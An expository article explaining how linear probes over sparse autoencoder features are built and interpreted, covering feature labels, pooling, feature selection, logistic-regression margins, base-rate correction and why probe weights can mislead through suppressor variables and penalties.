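# Linear probes and sparse feature margins as evidence that a concept is present

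## Concepts, sparse features and the score that combines them

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output. Simple formulas can often recover properties of the text from those numbers, such as which language a passage is in, whether a film review is favourable, or whether a request concerns biological weapons. One of the simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each of a few of the numbers by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant. The total is called the margin, and the property counts as present if the margin is above zero.

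Much of the interest in such scores comes from their use in monitoring. A probe uses numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation at run time, whereas asking a model to judge each conversation takes another pass over the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compare the two approaches on OpenAI's moderation categories, especially harassment and violence. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect prompts about biological weapons. Such scores are also attractive because people can sometimes interpret them. If each number in the sum has a short English description, a probe for anger becomes a readable list, with insults counting for anger and a polite closing counting against it. Whether that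 reading is correct depends on where the numbers, descriptions and weights come from.

### Activations and linear probes

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Most studies of sparse features take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of an email can hold information about the whole email, but it isn't guaranteed to.

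A concept is a property that a person can name and that a text or situation has or lacks, such as anger, deception or being in French. To build a probe for one, a researcher labels a set of texts, records the model's activations on them, and looks for weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high on texts with the concept and low on the rest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what biological neurons represent, and to Guillaume Alain, who adapted it to artificial networks in 2016.

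A dense probe uses the whole activation vector. It often classifies well but explains little, because its thousands of weights attach to coordinates that seldom mean anything individually. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A network has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so it packs them into overlapping directions (superposition), and a single neuron then responds to many unrelated properties. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with the coordinates in the first place.

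Gurnee and colleagues tried to make probes easier to interpret again by limiting each one to at most k neurons. They used these k-sparse probes to test for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers responded to a mix of word patterns, while some in the middle layers appeared to respond to only one property, such as Python code. Later work applied the same method to units that come closer than neurons to having a single meaning.

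### Sparse autoencoders

Those units come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, set it up as follows. For an activation x, the encoder computes one number per feature:

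fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training determines the vector eᵢ and the constant cᵢ. Because of the maximum, a feature's value is either zero or positive, and researchers say that the feature fires when it is positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers alone:

x̂ = d₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

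‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term grows with the reconstruction error and the right-hand term with the total activity of the features, so training favors solutions in which few features are active on any one token. Other designs limit the number of active features directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the TopK variant, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tillman and Mossing's SAE was a TopK model with about 512,000 features, of which 64 could be active on a token during training.

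Only a small fraction of the features in these codes are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each of them fewer than 300 fired on an average token. A more ordinary open SAE, for one layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, has 16,384 features with about 82 (0.5%) active, according to its page on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of sparse features.

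Nobody supplies the SAE with a list of concepts. The idea behind the design, as Peng and colleagues put it, is that a large body of text covers a great many concepts while one sentence contains few, so a code with few active entries has a fair chance of giving each concept its own entry. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is a definition, and a given feature may or may not meet it. (Vocabulary varies: some papers say "latent" for a sparse feature, and Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for the property in the text, which is closer to what "concept" means above.)

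An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance, which could leave up to 35% outside the features. Information about a concept that lies only in that remainder cannot contribute to a sparse margin. The remainder can contain useful information. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that their SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the full activations. They did not pursue the result, but guessed that the sparsity penalty shrinks feature values and so leaves a little of every feature behind. Peng and colleagues also cite lost information to explain why sparse probes seldom beat dense ones, as Kantamneni and colleagues found. The main remaining argument for sparse probes is that they are easier to interpret.

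### Feature labels

A trained SAE yields thousands of unnamed features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show the model texts on which the feature has a high value alongside texts on which it has a low one, and ask what the high-value texts share. To grade the label, they have a language model mark new texts for the concept it names, then measure how well those marks agree with the feature's actual values.

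Labels of this kind are based mostly on a feature's strongest activations, and its weaker ones can look quite different. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of several features against the proposed description. Strong activations matched it very well, but weaker ones matched less closely. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from the published graph that under 10% of that feature's activations are strong enough to justify the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of the label as an account of what the feature does in the model, but it helps less with a margin, because a probe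 multiplies weak activations by the same weight as strong ones, and the weak ones can add up in a sum over a hundred features.

Templeton and colleagues also report more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label than how reliably text fits the label when the feature fires. A feature with an accurate label can still fail to fire on many of the texts that the label describes.

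A feature's label is sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two labels for the same feature can also disagree about whether it tracks a concept or a surface cue, which is a word, punctuation mark or style that often accompanies a concept without constituting it. Neuronpedia lists two descriptions, written by two language models, for one feature of the larger Gemma-2-9B model. "References to computers and related technologies" names a concept, while "the word 'computer' in various contexts" names a surface cue. A list of the top-activating texts may not distinguish between these descriptions, but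 testing the feature on a text about laptops that never contains the word "computer" would.

### What it means for a concept to be present

Someone who reports that a probe found anger in a text may be making any of several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The claim may be that the text's writer is angry, or writes as an angry person would. People can check this by reading the text, without access to the model. But a text can mention anger without expressing it, as a newspaper report on a furious crowd might. Sparse features do not always separate mentioning from expressing. Templeton and colleagues describe features that activate both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities, and a feature for anger could well behave the same way.

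The claim may instead be that the activations carry information about whether the text is angry. The standard evidence is a probe that predicts the label on texts it was not fitted on. This is easier to establish than it sounds, because the probe can use anything that correlates with anger in the collection. If the angry texts contain most of the exclamation marks, a probe that detects only punctuation will do well, and the activations will still carry information about the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, make this objection to work that looks for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with direct answers. The two kinds of text differ in stock words such as "wait" and "let" as well as in reasoning, so a difference in a feature's activation between them could reflect either.

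Third, the claim could mean that the model uses its representation of anger, so that its output would change if that representation were missing. Testing this requires an intervention. For instance, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, set one feature to zero in the middle of the computation and measure the effect on a later quantity, such as how far the score of the correct next token exceeds the scores of the alternatives. Fitting a probe involves no intervention. It uses only the activations at one layer and the researcher's labels, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with those activations. A margin can therefore be arbitrarily large even when nothing the probe detects affects the model's output.

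Templeton and colleagues want two separate kinds of evidence before they trust an interpretation of a feature. The concept should be reliably present when the feature fires, which they call specificity, and changing the feature should have the expected effect on behaviour. When discussing features related to lying, they also warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different.

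### From labelled texts to a fitted probe

The researcher starts by collecting texts that contain the concept and a contrast set of texts that don't. The contrast set determines which neighbouring concepts the probe must learn to distinguish from the target, and the probe's weights may also reflect any concept it doesn't rule out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for names of politicians. If the contrast set contains only names of other people, the probe cannot distinguish a representation of politicians from one that responds to all political content. If it contains random words, the probe cannot distinguish politicians from people in general, since few random words are names.

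One answer is to write matched pairs. The LessWrong post *making linear probes interpretable* uses 64 of them for the concept of AI and computers, such as "Neural networks learn patterns from data" and "Students learn patterns from textbooks". Matching keeps sentence structure roughly constant but doesn't control for vocabulary, and the sentences in this pair differ in their technical wording.

Next the researcher runs every text through the model and passes the activations through the SAE's encoder. For a 200-token email, the 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma produces about 3.3 million numbers, nearly all of them zero. To get one number per feature for the whole email, the researcher pools these over tokens, commonly in one of three ways. Kantamneni and colleagues take the values at the last token. Tillman and Mossing take each feature's maximum over all tokens, as do Ma and colleagues, who reason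 that a maximum keeps the most salient activation and is less sensitive to text length and repetition. Gurnee and colleagues also consider the mean, but caution that pooling over a stretch of French text can no longer separate a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

The best pooling method can depend on the prompts. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, maximum pooling did best on machine-generated prompts, while using the last token did best on human-written ones. They point out that maximum pooling gives the classifier roughly a hundred times as many active features per prompt, and so more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

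Then comes selection. With thousands of features and perhaps a few hundred texts, most researchers keep only the features that look most useful. The simplest score is the difference in means: average the feature over the texts with the concept, average it over the contrast set, subtract. Cohen's d divides that difference by the feature's typical spread within each group,

d = (mean with concept − mean in contrast set) / pooled standard deviation

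and the ANOVA F-score, for two groups, ranks features exactly as the size of d does, because F equals d² times a factor that depends only on the number of texts. The two families can disagree sharply. Say one feature averages 5.0 on angry texts and 4.0 on the others with a standard deviation of 4, and another averages 0.6 and 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference in means favours the former, 1.0 against 0.5. By Cohen's d it is 0.25 against 2.0, and the latter wins easily.

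Ignoring the sign of the difference when ranking features also affects which ones are selected. Kantamneni and colleagues rank by absolute difference, so they include features that fire mainly on the contrast set, and many negative weights come from these features. Ma and colleagues rank by d itself, so they keep only features that fire more on reasoning text. The benchmark *MAxBench* (2026) scores each feature by its best Matthews correlation coefficient with the labels over nine thresholds and keeps the top 16.

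All of these scores judge features one at a time. Two features that fire on the same word will both rank high, and a feature that helps only in combination with another may rank low. Searching over whole sets would avoid this, but there are around 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 16 features from 16,384. Gurnee and colleagues narrow the candidates by difference in means, then use an algorithm that provably finds the best set of neurons among them when the set size k is small. Chanin and colleagues use a faster method, which fits a probe with a sparsity penalty on all the features, keeps those with the largest weights, and fits again on those.

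| Work | Pooling | Score for selection | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last token | absolute difference in means | 16 or 128 |
| Tillman and Mossing | maximum | absolute difference in means | about 1,000 |
| Ma and colleagues | maximum | Cohen's d | 100 |
| Chanin and colleagues | the token in question | size of weight in a penalised probe | 1 to 15 |
| *making linear probes interpretable* | last token | ANOVA F-score | 2,000 before fitting |

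What remains is to fit the weights, nearly always by logistic regression. The margin is

m = b + Σ wᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the pooled value of feature i, wᵢ its signed weight and b a constant. Logistic regression turns the margin into a probability through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of zero gives 0.5, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Fitting means choosing b and the weights so that the labels of the training texts come out as probable as possible, minus a penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. The L2 penalty uses squares; it shrinks weights without eliminating them and tends to share weight among features that fire together. An elastic net mixes the two.

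In *making linear probes interpretable*, cross-validation over penalty mixtures selected pure L1, which left 82 features with nonzero weights. The probe classified all the training texts and 88.5% of the validation texts correctly. The reported precision and recall match 23 correct answers out of 26, so the 82 weights seem to have been fitted on about a hundred training texts. That is too few to interpret any single weight precisely.

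### A probe for anger

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the procedure has produced a probe for "the writer is angry" with three features, whose labels are insults, exclamation marks and polite closing. The weights are +1.2, +0.6 and −0.9, and b is −0.8:

m = −0.8 + 1.2 × insults + 0.6 × exclamation marks − 0.9 × polite closing

| Text | Insults | Exclamation marks | Polite closing | Margin | Probability |
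|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive complaint | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Cheerful birthday message | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| The same complaint, ending "with kind regards" | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The birthday message gets the same score as the abusive complaint even though the fitting worked correctly. If the contrast set consisted of calm business letters, exclamation marks did distinguish the angry texts, and the weight of +0.6 reflects that. The weight would probably have been close to zero if the contrast set had included birthday messages.

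In the complaint with the polite ending, the writer is as angry as before and the insults still contribute +1.8, but the closing contributes −1.8. The text therefore gets the same margin as a bus timetable on which no feature fires. The closing's weight is −0.9 because polite closings were rarer in the angry training texts than in the others. This doesn't show that politeness removes anger, or that the closing is evidence of some opposite state. (A feature with no connection to the concept can even get a negative weight because it cancels noise in another feature; statisticians call it a suppressor.) The margin alone cannot distinguish "no evidence" from "strong evidence on both sides". The separate products wᵢ fᵢ can, so they are worth reporting alongside any margin.

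### Why the margin is not a degree of presence

The margin estimates how strongly the features support one label over the other. In the example, insults at 3.0 would give a margin of 2.8 and a probability of 0.94. That is stronger evidence that the writer is angry than a margin of 1.0, but it doesn't mean the writer is angrier. The training labels recorded only whether a writer was angry, so the probe could not learn degrees of anger from them. A mildly irritated writer who uses several stock insults can score far above a furious one who writes coldly.

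The number also depends on choices unrelated to the text, such as the scale of each feature. An SAE could halve a feature's values, double its decoder direction and reconstruct the activations exactly as before. Templeton and colleagues remove this freedom by multiplying each value by the length of the decoder direction, but not everyone follows this convention. If a different SAE put insults at 3.0 where the first had 1.5, an unpenalised fit would halve the weight and return the same margin. With an L1 penalty, scale affects the fit. The penalty on a weight of 0.6 is half that on a weight of 1.2, so the fit favours features with larger values. Comparing the weights of two features therefore means little without knowing their scales.

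Pooling also affects the margin. In a long email with one outburst near the top, the insults feature might reach 1.5 on one of 50 tokens and stay at zero on the rest. With the weights of the example, maximum pooling gives a margin of 1.0, mean pooling gives about −0.76 because the mean is only 0.03, and last-token pooling gives −0.8. In practice one would fit new weights for each kind of pooling, so margins from probes with different pooling do not share a scale. As a text gets longer, a feature's maximum can rise but not fall, so under maximum pooling length pushes up the contributions of features with positive weights and pushes down those of features with negative weights.

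The strength of the penalty also affects the probability. Suppose a stronger penalty halved all the weights and the constant. Every text would keep its place in the ranking, but the abusive complaint's margin would drop from 1.0 to 0.5, and its probability from 0.73 to 0.62. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten penalty values, spread over ten orders of magnitude, and choose the one with the best AUC on validation data. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a probe and a copy with all its margins halved have the same AUC. Choosing the penalty by AUC is a good way to choose a classifier, but it doesn't check whether a probability of 0.73 is right 73% of the time.

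### Correcting for the base rate

The largest distortion usually comes from how common the concept was in the training set. Researchers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as Tillman and Mossing always did for their moderation probes. This makes the prior odds even, and logistic regression builds those odds into the constant b, but the concept may be rare in real traffic.

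If the base rate was π₀ in training and is π where the probe is at work, Bayes' rule gives the corrected log-odds:

m′ = m + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

When the training data is balanced, the last term is zero. If one text in 1,000 is angry, the middle term is ln(1/999), or −6.91. A margin of 1.0 then becomes −5.91, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.0027.

Counting texts gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts are angry, and a tenth of those, 10 texts, have a margin near 1.0. In the balanced set, angry texts outnumbered the others at that margin by 2.72 to 1, so the share of non-angry texts there must be 10% divided by 2.72, or about 3.7%. That is roughly 3,675 of the 99,900 non-angry texts, so only 10 of the roughly 3,700 texts near that margin are angry. To reach even odds, a text would need a margin of 6.9, which in the example requires the insults feature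 to have an activation of about 6.4 with no other feature active.

The shift is smaller when the concept is common. The harassment test set of Tillman and Mossing had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and at that rate a margin of 1.0 from a balanced probe corresponds to a probability of about 0.52. Gurnee and colleagues mention giving the rarer positive examples more weight during fitting, so that the probe misses fewer of them. This class weighting acts like a higher base rate in training, so π₀ should then be the weighted rate.

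Standard accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. The correction adds the same constant to every margin, so it does not change AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes at 19 class ratios, from 5% to 95% positive, but each test set had the same ratio as its training set, so the mismatch never arose. A probe that flags 90% of angry texts and only 5% of the others looks good by most measures, but in the stream of 100,000 it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

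The formula assumes that only the proportions of angry and non-angry texts have changed, and that each group looks as it did in training. This assumption fails for the anger probe if the contrast set contained business letters and the new stream contains birthday messages. Exclamation marks are then much more common in non-angry texts than they were in training, and adjusting b can't correct the +0.6 weight on them.

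## What the sign and size of a weight mean in theory

In a fitted probe, a positive weight reliably means that a feature points to the concept, and a negative weight that it points away, only if the features are uncorrelated with each other. If they are correlated, a feature can have a large negative weight even if it has nothing to do with the concept or fires more often when the concept is present. Most of the theory comes from neuroscience, where researchers fit the same kind of classifier to brain recordings, but the mathematics applies to any weighted sum.

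### What a weight holds constant

In a fitted margin, the weight wᵢ is the change in log-odds when feature i rises by one unit and the other selected features stay fixed. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) stress in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a weight therefore measures what a feature contributes alongside the rest of the model, not how well it predicts by itself. Adding or dropping one feature can change the size and sign of every other weight, even if the texts and labels stay the same.

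Least-squares regression chooses weights to minimise the squared difference between the score and a label coded 0 or 1. The weight of one feature can be found exactly by predicting that feature from all the other selected features, then regressing the label on the part that the prediction misses. The weight therefore depends only on that part of the feature. If the other features predict the feature almost perfectly, the remaining part is small and may relate to the concept quite differently from the feature as a whole. Logistic regression has no equally simple formula, but its weights are also conditional on the other selected features.

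### A feature that cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example. Let s be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let d be some other property, which they call a distractor. There are two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose feature x₁ = s + d responds to both the concept s and a distractor d, while feature x₂ = d responds only to the distractor. Subtracting them gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the weights (1, −1) recover the concept without error. If s and d are independent, x₂ alone predicts the concept no better than chance, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues point out that one can infer from the two nonzero weights only that at least one of the features carries the signal.

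In a probe for requests about biological weapons, x₁ might fire on both those requests and ordinary microbiology, while x₂ fires only on microbiology. Subtracting x₂ removes false alarms from biology students' requests. Someone who sees the weight of −1 on the microbiology feature might conclude that microbiology makes a request less likely to concern weapons, which is false in this example.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight of the feature that carries the signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages on channel 1 (1.5 and −1.5) but the same average on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the best combination of the two, in which channel 2 has twice the weight of channel 1.

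Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for two such features with Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the best weights are proportional to

(1, −ρσ₁/σ₂)

The second entry, the suppressor's weight, depends on the noise and not on the concept. Its sign is opposite to that of the noise correlation, and its relative size depends on how noisy each feature is. In the example above, ρ is about −0.77 and σ₁/σ₂ is about 2.61, so the formula gives 2.

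### A negative weight on a feature that favours the concept

The distractor can be correlated with the concept. Suppose it occurs in 70 of 100 texts with the concept and in 30 of 100 texts without it.

| Concept | Distractor | x₁ | x₂ | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2 | 1 | 70 |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 | 70 |

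Now x₂ is decent evidence for the concept. It fires on 70 texts with the concept and 30 without, and a logistic regression on x₂ alone would give it a weight of about +1.69. But x₁ − x₂ still equals s in every row, so the two-feature probe that recovers the concept exactly still has weights (1, −1). (These texts are perfectly separable, so an unpenalised logistic regression would keep increasing its weights without limit. With a very weak L2 penalty they are large and close to the ratio 1 to −1.)

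The two middle rows explain the sign. When x₁ is 0 or 2, it alone determines whether the concept is present. When x₁ is 1, which happens on 60 texts, x₂ fires on all 30 that lack the concept and on none of the 30 that have it. For these 60 texts, x₂ is perfect evidence against the concept, so the weight of −1 is right. The weight doesn't describe how x₂ relates to the concept in texts generally.

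### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues call a probe a backward model because it runs from the data to the concept. To find out which features reflect the extracted signal, they turn it into a forward model, which describes the features as a function of the score. With the averages subtracted, it is

x = a m + noise

where the noise is uncorrelated with m. The vector a is the activation pattern. Taking the covariance of both sides with m gives Cov(x, m) = a Var(m), and since m is the weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, m) is also Cov(x)w. So

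a = Cov(x)w / Var(m)

The division only rescales the vector, so people usually write a ∝ Cov(x)w, or just a = Cov(x)w. Each entry is the average change in a feature per unit of margin.

For the two features with independent s and d, the covariance matrix has rows (σₛ² + σ_d², σ_d²) and (σ_d², σ_d²), where σₛ² and σ_d² are the variances of s and d. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives the pattern (σₛ², 0), which is proportional to (1, 0) and correctly has a zero entry for x₂.

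In the 70/30 case the pattern is (1.4, 0.4), so x₂ gets a positive entry despite its negative weight. These entries equal the differences in means, since x₁ averages 1.7 with the concept and 0.3 without it, and x₂ averages 0.7 with it and 0.3 without it. Haufe and colleagues prove that for least-squares fits, including linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. For a two-class label, that covariance is proportional to the difference in means. Researchers who select features by difference in means have therefore computed something very close to the pattern before they fit any weights.

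The equality does not hold for penalised fits or logistic regression. In those cases, the pattern describes the probe the researcher actually has, whereas the difference in means describes only the labelled texts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) defends using the model's output on these grounds, since an analysis based on the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

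The table gives the values for x₂ in four versions of the example, with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept.

| Probe | Distractor with / without the concept | Weight on x₂ | Pattern entry for x₂ | Difference in means of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 50% / 50% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 70% / 30% | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 30% / 70% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| x₁ alone | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

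A weight of −1 is compatible with a positive relation to the concept, a negative one, or none.

### How far weights stray in practice

To see how serious the problem is beyond a two-feature example, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so the upper right had no relation to the class. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, fitted logistic regressions, and compared the results with the true signal pattern. The weights had a correlation with that pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with L2. For the activation patterns computed from the same weights, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99, as it was for the covariance of each channel with the label.

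All the fits had large, mostly negative weights in the upper-right corner, and these were stable enough across datasets that a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. Repeating the fit to check that a negative weight persists is good practice, but it only rules out chance, because a suppressor's weight can persist too.

The distractor made up 60% of the simulated data and the signal 10%. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples are special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of an epilepsy patient at rest, divided the time at random into two fake conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that had it. Electrodes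 without the signal ranked above electrodes with it only when the signal was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. They concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for real differences between conditions, but that it isn't easy to tell whether a given dataset is one of those cases.

This correction is fair but covers only the size of the weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda ranked electrodes by averaging the absolute values of the weights, which discards the signs. People interpreting a sparse probe usually want to know the sign.

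The weights depend on the structure of the noise as well as its strength. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that a distractor moving several features together forces the weight vector to be perpendicular to the distractor's direction. If that direction changes, the weights must change too, even when the signal stays the same. Noise that is equally strong in all directions can't be cancelled this way, so the weights line up with the signal. More generally, when the selected features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to aᵢ ∝ Var(xᵢ)wᵢ, and every weight has the same sign as its pattern entry. With 16 or 128 selected features, the covariance matrix is easy to compute and shows how far a probe is from this case.

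### What penalties do to correlated features

The penalty on large weights can change a suppressor's sign. Take the 70/30 texts again and fit the label by least squares, adding λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error:

| λ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.02 |

The texts and labels are the same in all three rows. As the L2 penalty grows, the weights shrink and become closer to proportional to each feature's own covariance with the label, which is positive for x₂. This fits the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, where the L2 weights came closest to the true pattern. An L1 penalty instead shrinks the weight on x₂ from −1 to zero and keeps it there, so x₂ either has a negative weight or is missing from the list. Researchers usually choose the penalty that performs best on validation data, and whether x₂ counts for or against the concept may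 depend on that choice.

L1 penalties are also a problem when two features carry the same information. Suppose two features always have identical values and the best total weight for them is 1.2. The L1 penalty is proportional to 1.2 however the fit divides that weight between them. The L2 penalty is proportional to 1.44 if all the weight is on one feature and 0.72 if it is split equally, so L2 splits the weight. When two features are nearly identical, small chance differences in the training sample determine which one gets more weight under L1, and the other may get none. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of two equally informative voxels (small volumes of brain in a scan), where an L1-penalised decoder may arbitrarily keep only one.

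A feature's absence from a sparse probe is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the concept, because a probe trained on a second sample of texts could select different features and be just as accurate. A probe that selects few features also doesn't show that few features reflect the concept. Haufe and colleagues warn that sparse weights can extract a signal that many channels carry, and that isolating a signal present in only one channel may require many weights.

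### Contrast sets, silent features and scale

Even without suppressors, the sign of a weight is relative to the contrast set. Linear discriminant analysis makes this explicit, because its weights are

w = Cov(x)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values with and without the concept. Changing the contrast set changes μ₋ and usually the covariances too.

Suppose a probe for legal threats uses only one feature, for formal language, which averages 0.5 on the threats, 0.2 on a collection of text messages and 0.8 on a collection of contracts. The feature gets a positive weight if the probe is trained against the text messages and a negative weight if it is trained against the contracts. Neither probe is wrong, because the sign depends on the comparison texts as well as the threats. The same is true of the sign of the exclamation mark weight in the anger probe.

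A sparse feature never goes below zero, whereas a voltage in a brain recording can fall below its average as easily as it rises above it. A negative weight on a sparse feature therefore lowers the margin only on texts where the feature fires, and the feature adds nothing on other texts. The constant b is the margin on a text where no selected feature fires, so it includes the effect of the feature's usual absence along with everything else that is true of such a text.

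This matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 5% of texts, always at 1.0, with a weight of −2. It contributes nothing on 95% of texts and divides the odds by about 7.4 on the rest. If it is uncorrelated with the other features, its pattern entry is proportional to 0.0475 × −2, or −0.095. A feature that fires at 1.0 on half of all texts with a weight of −0.38 has the same entry, though it divides the odds by less than 1.5. The pattern averages over all texts, so it is a poor guide to how much a rare feature changes the margin when it fires.

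Comparing the sizes of weights also requires the features to be on a common scale. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write the suppressor example with arbitrary coefficients, x₁ = a₁s + d₁d and x₂ = d₂d. The weights that recover s are then 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). Depending on the coefficients, the weight on the suppressor x₂ can have either sign and can be larger in magnitude than the weight on the informative feature x₁.

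The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. For sparse features, the standard deviation combines how often a feature fires with how strongly. A feature that fires at 5.0 on 1% of texts and one that fires at 1.0 on half of them both have standard deviations of about 0.5. If their standardised weights are equal, the rare feature still moves the margin five times as far when it fires. It would help to report both the standardised weight and the feature's typical contribution on texts where it fires.

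### Other ways of explaining a score

More elaborate explanation methods might avoid these problems. Wilming and colleagues tested over a dozen of them on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels, with signal and distractor in the same corners as in the earlier simulation. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. Because they had built the images, they knew which pixels were related to the class and could measure how well each method ranked those pixels above the others.

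Many of the explanations were inaccurate even at the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were nearly perfect. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input and reports its weights, reached a median AUC of only about 0.6. Two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the classifier performs did no better. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, did moderately well. The activation pattern and related methods came close to 1. The pattern's success is unsurprising, since the data followed the linear model for which Haufe and colleagues had derived it. The failures are more informative, because the methods are popular and the problem was about as simple as such problems get.

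The two-feature analysis by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues shows why shuffling doesn't help. If x₂ is a suppressor, setting its weight to zero or shuffling its values brings back the noise it was cancelling, and the classifier's error rises. Both tests therefore assign importance to x₂ whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. A drop in accuracy after removing a feature from a probe shows that the probe relied on the feature, but not that the feature has anything to do with the concept.

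Breaking a margin into its products wᵢfᵢ has the same problem. On a text with both the concept and the distractor, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, so the products are +2 and −1. Half of the +2 comes from the distractor, and the −1 cancels that half. Kindermans and colleagues make the same criticism of explanation methods that multiply inputs by weights, because the distractor cancels in the total but remains in the separate terms. So a negative product isn't necessarily evidence against the concept.

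Gjølbye and colleagues extend the pattern to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation around one input, then uses training examples near that input to convert the approximation's weights into a pattern. In one test, the label depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign, and a third feature contained only noise shared with the other two. LIME, a version of SHAP and a gradient method all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did better than competing methods on a benchmark of 64 × 64 images with shapes hidden in noise. It needs enough training examples near the input, which could be a problem for sparse features that seldom fire.

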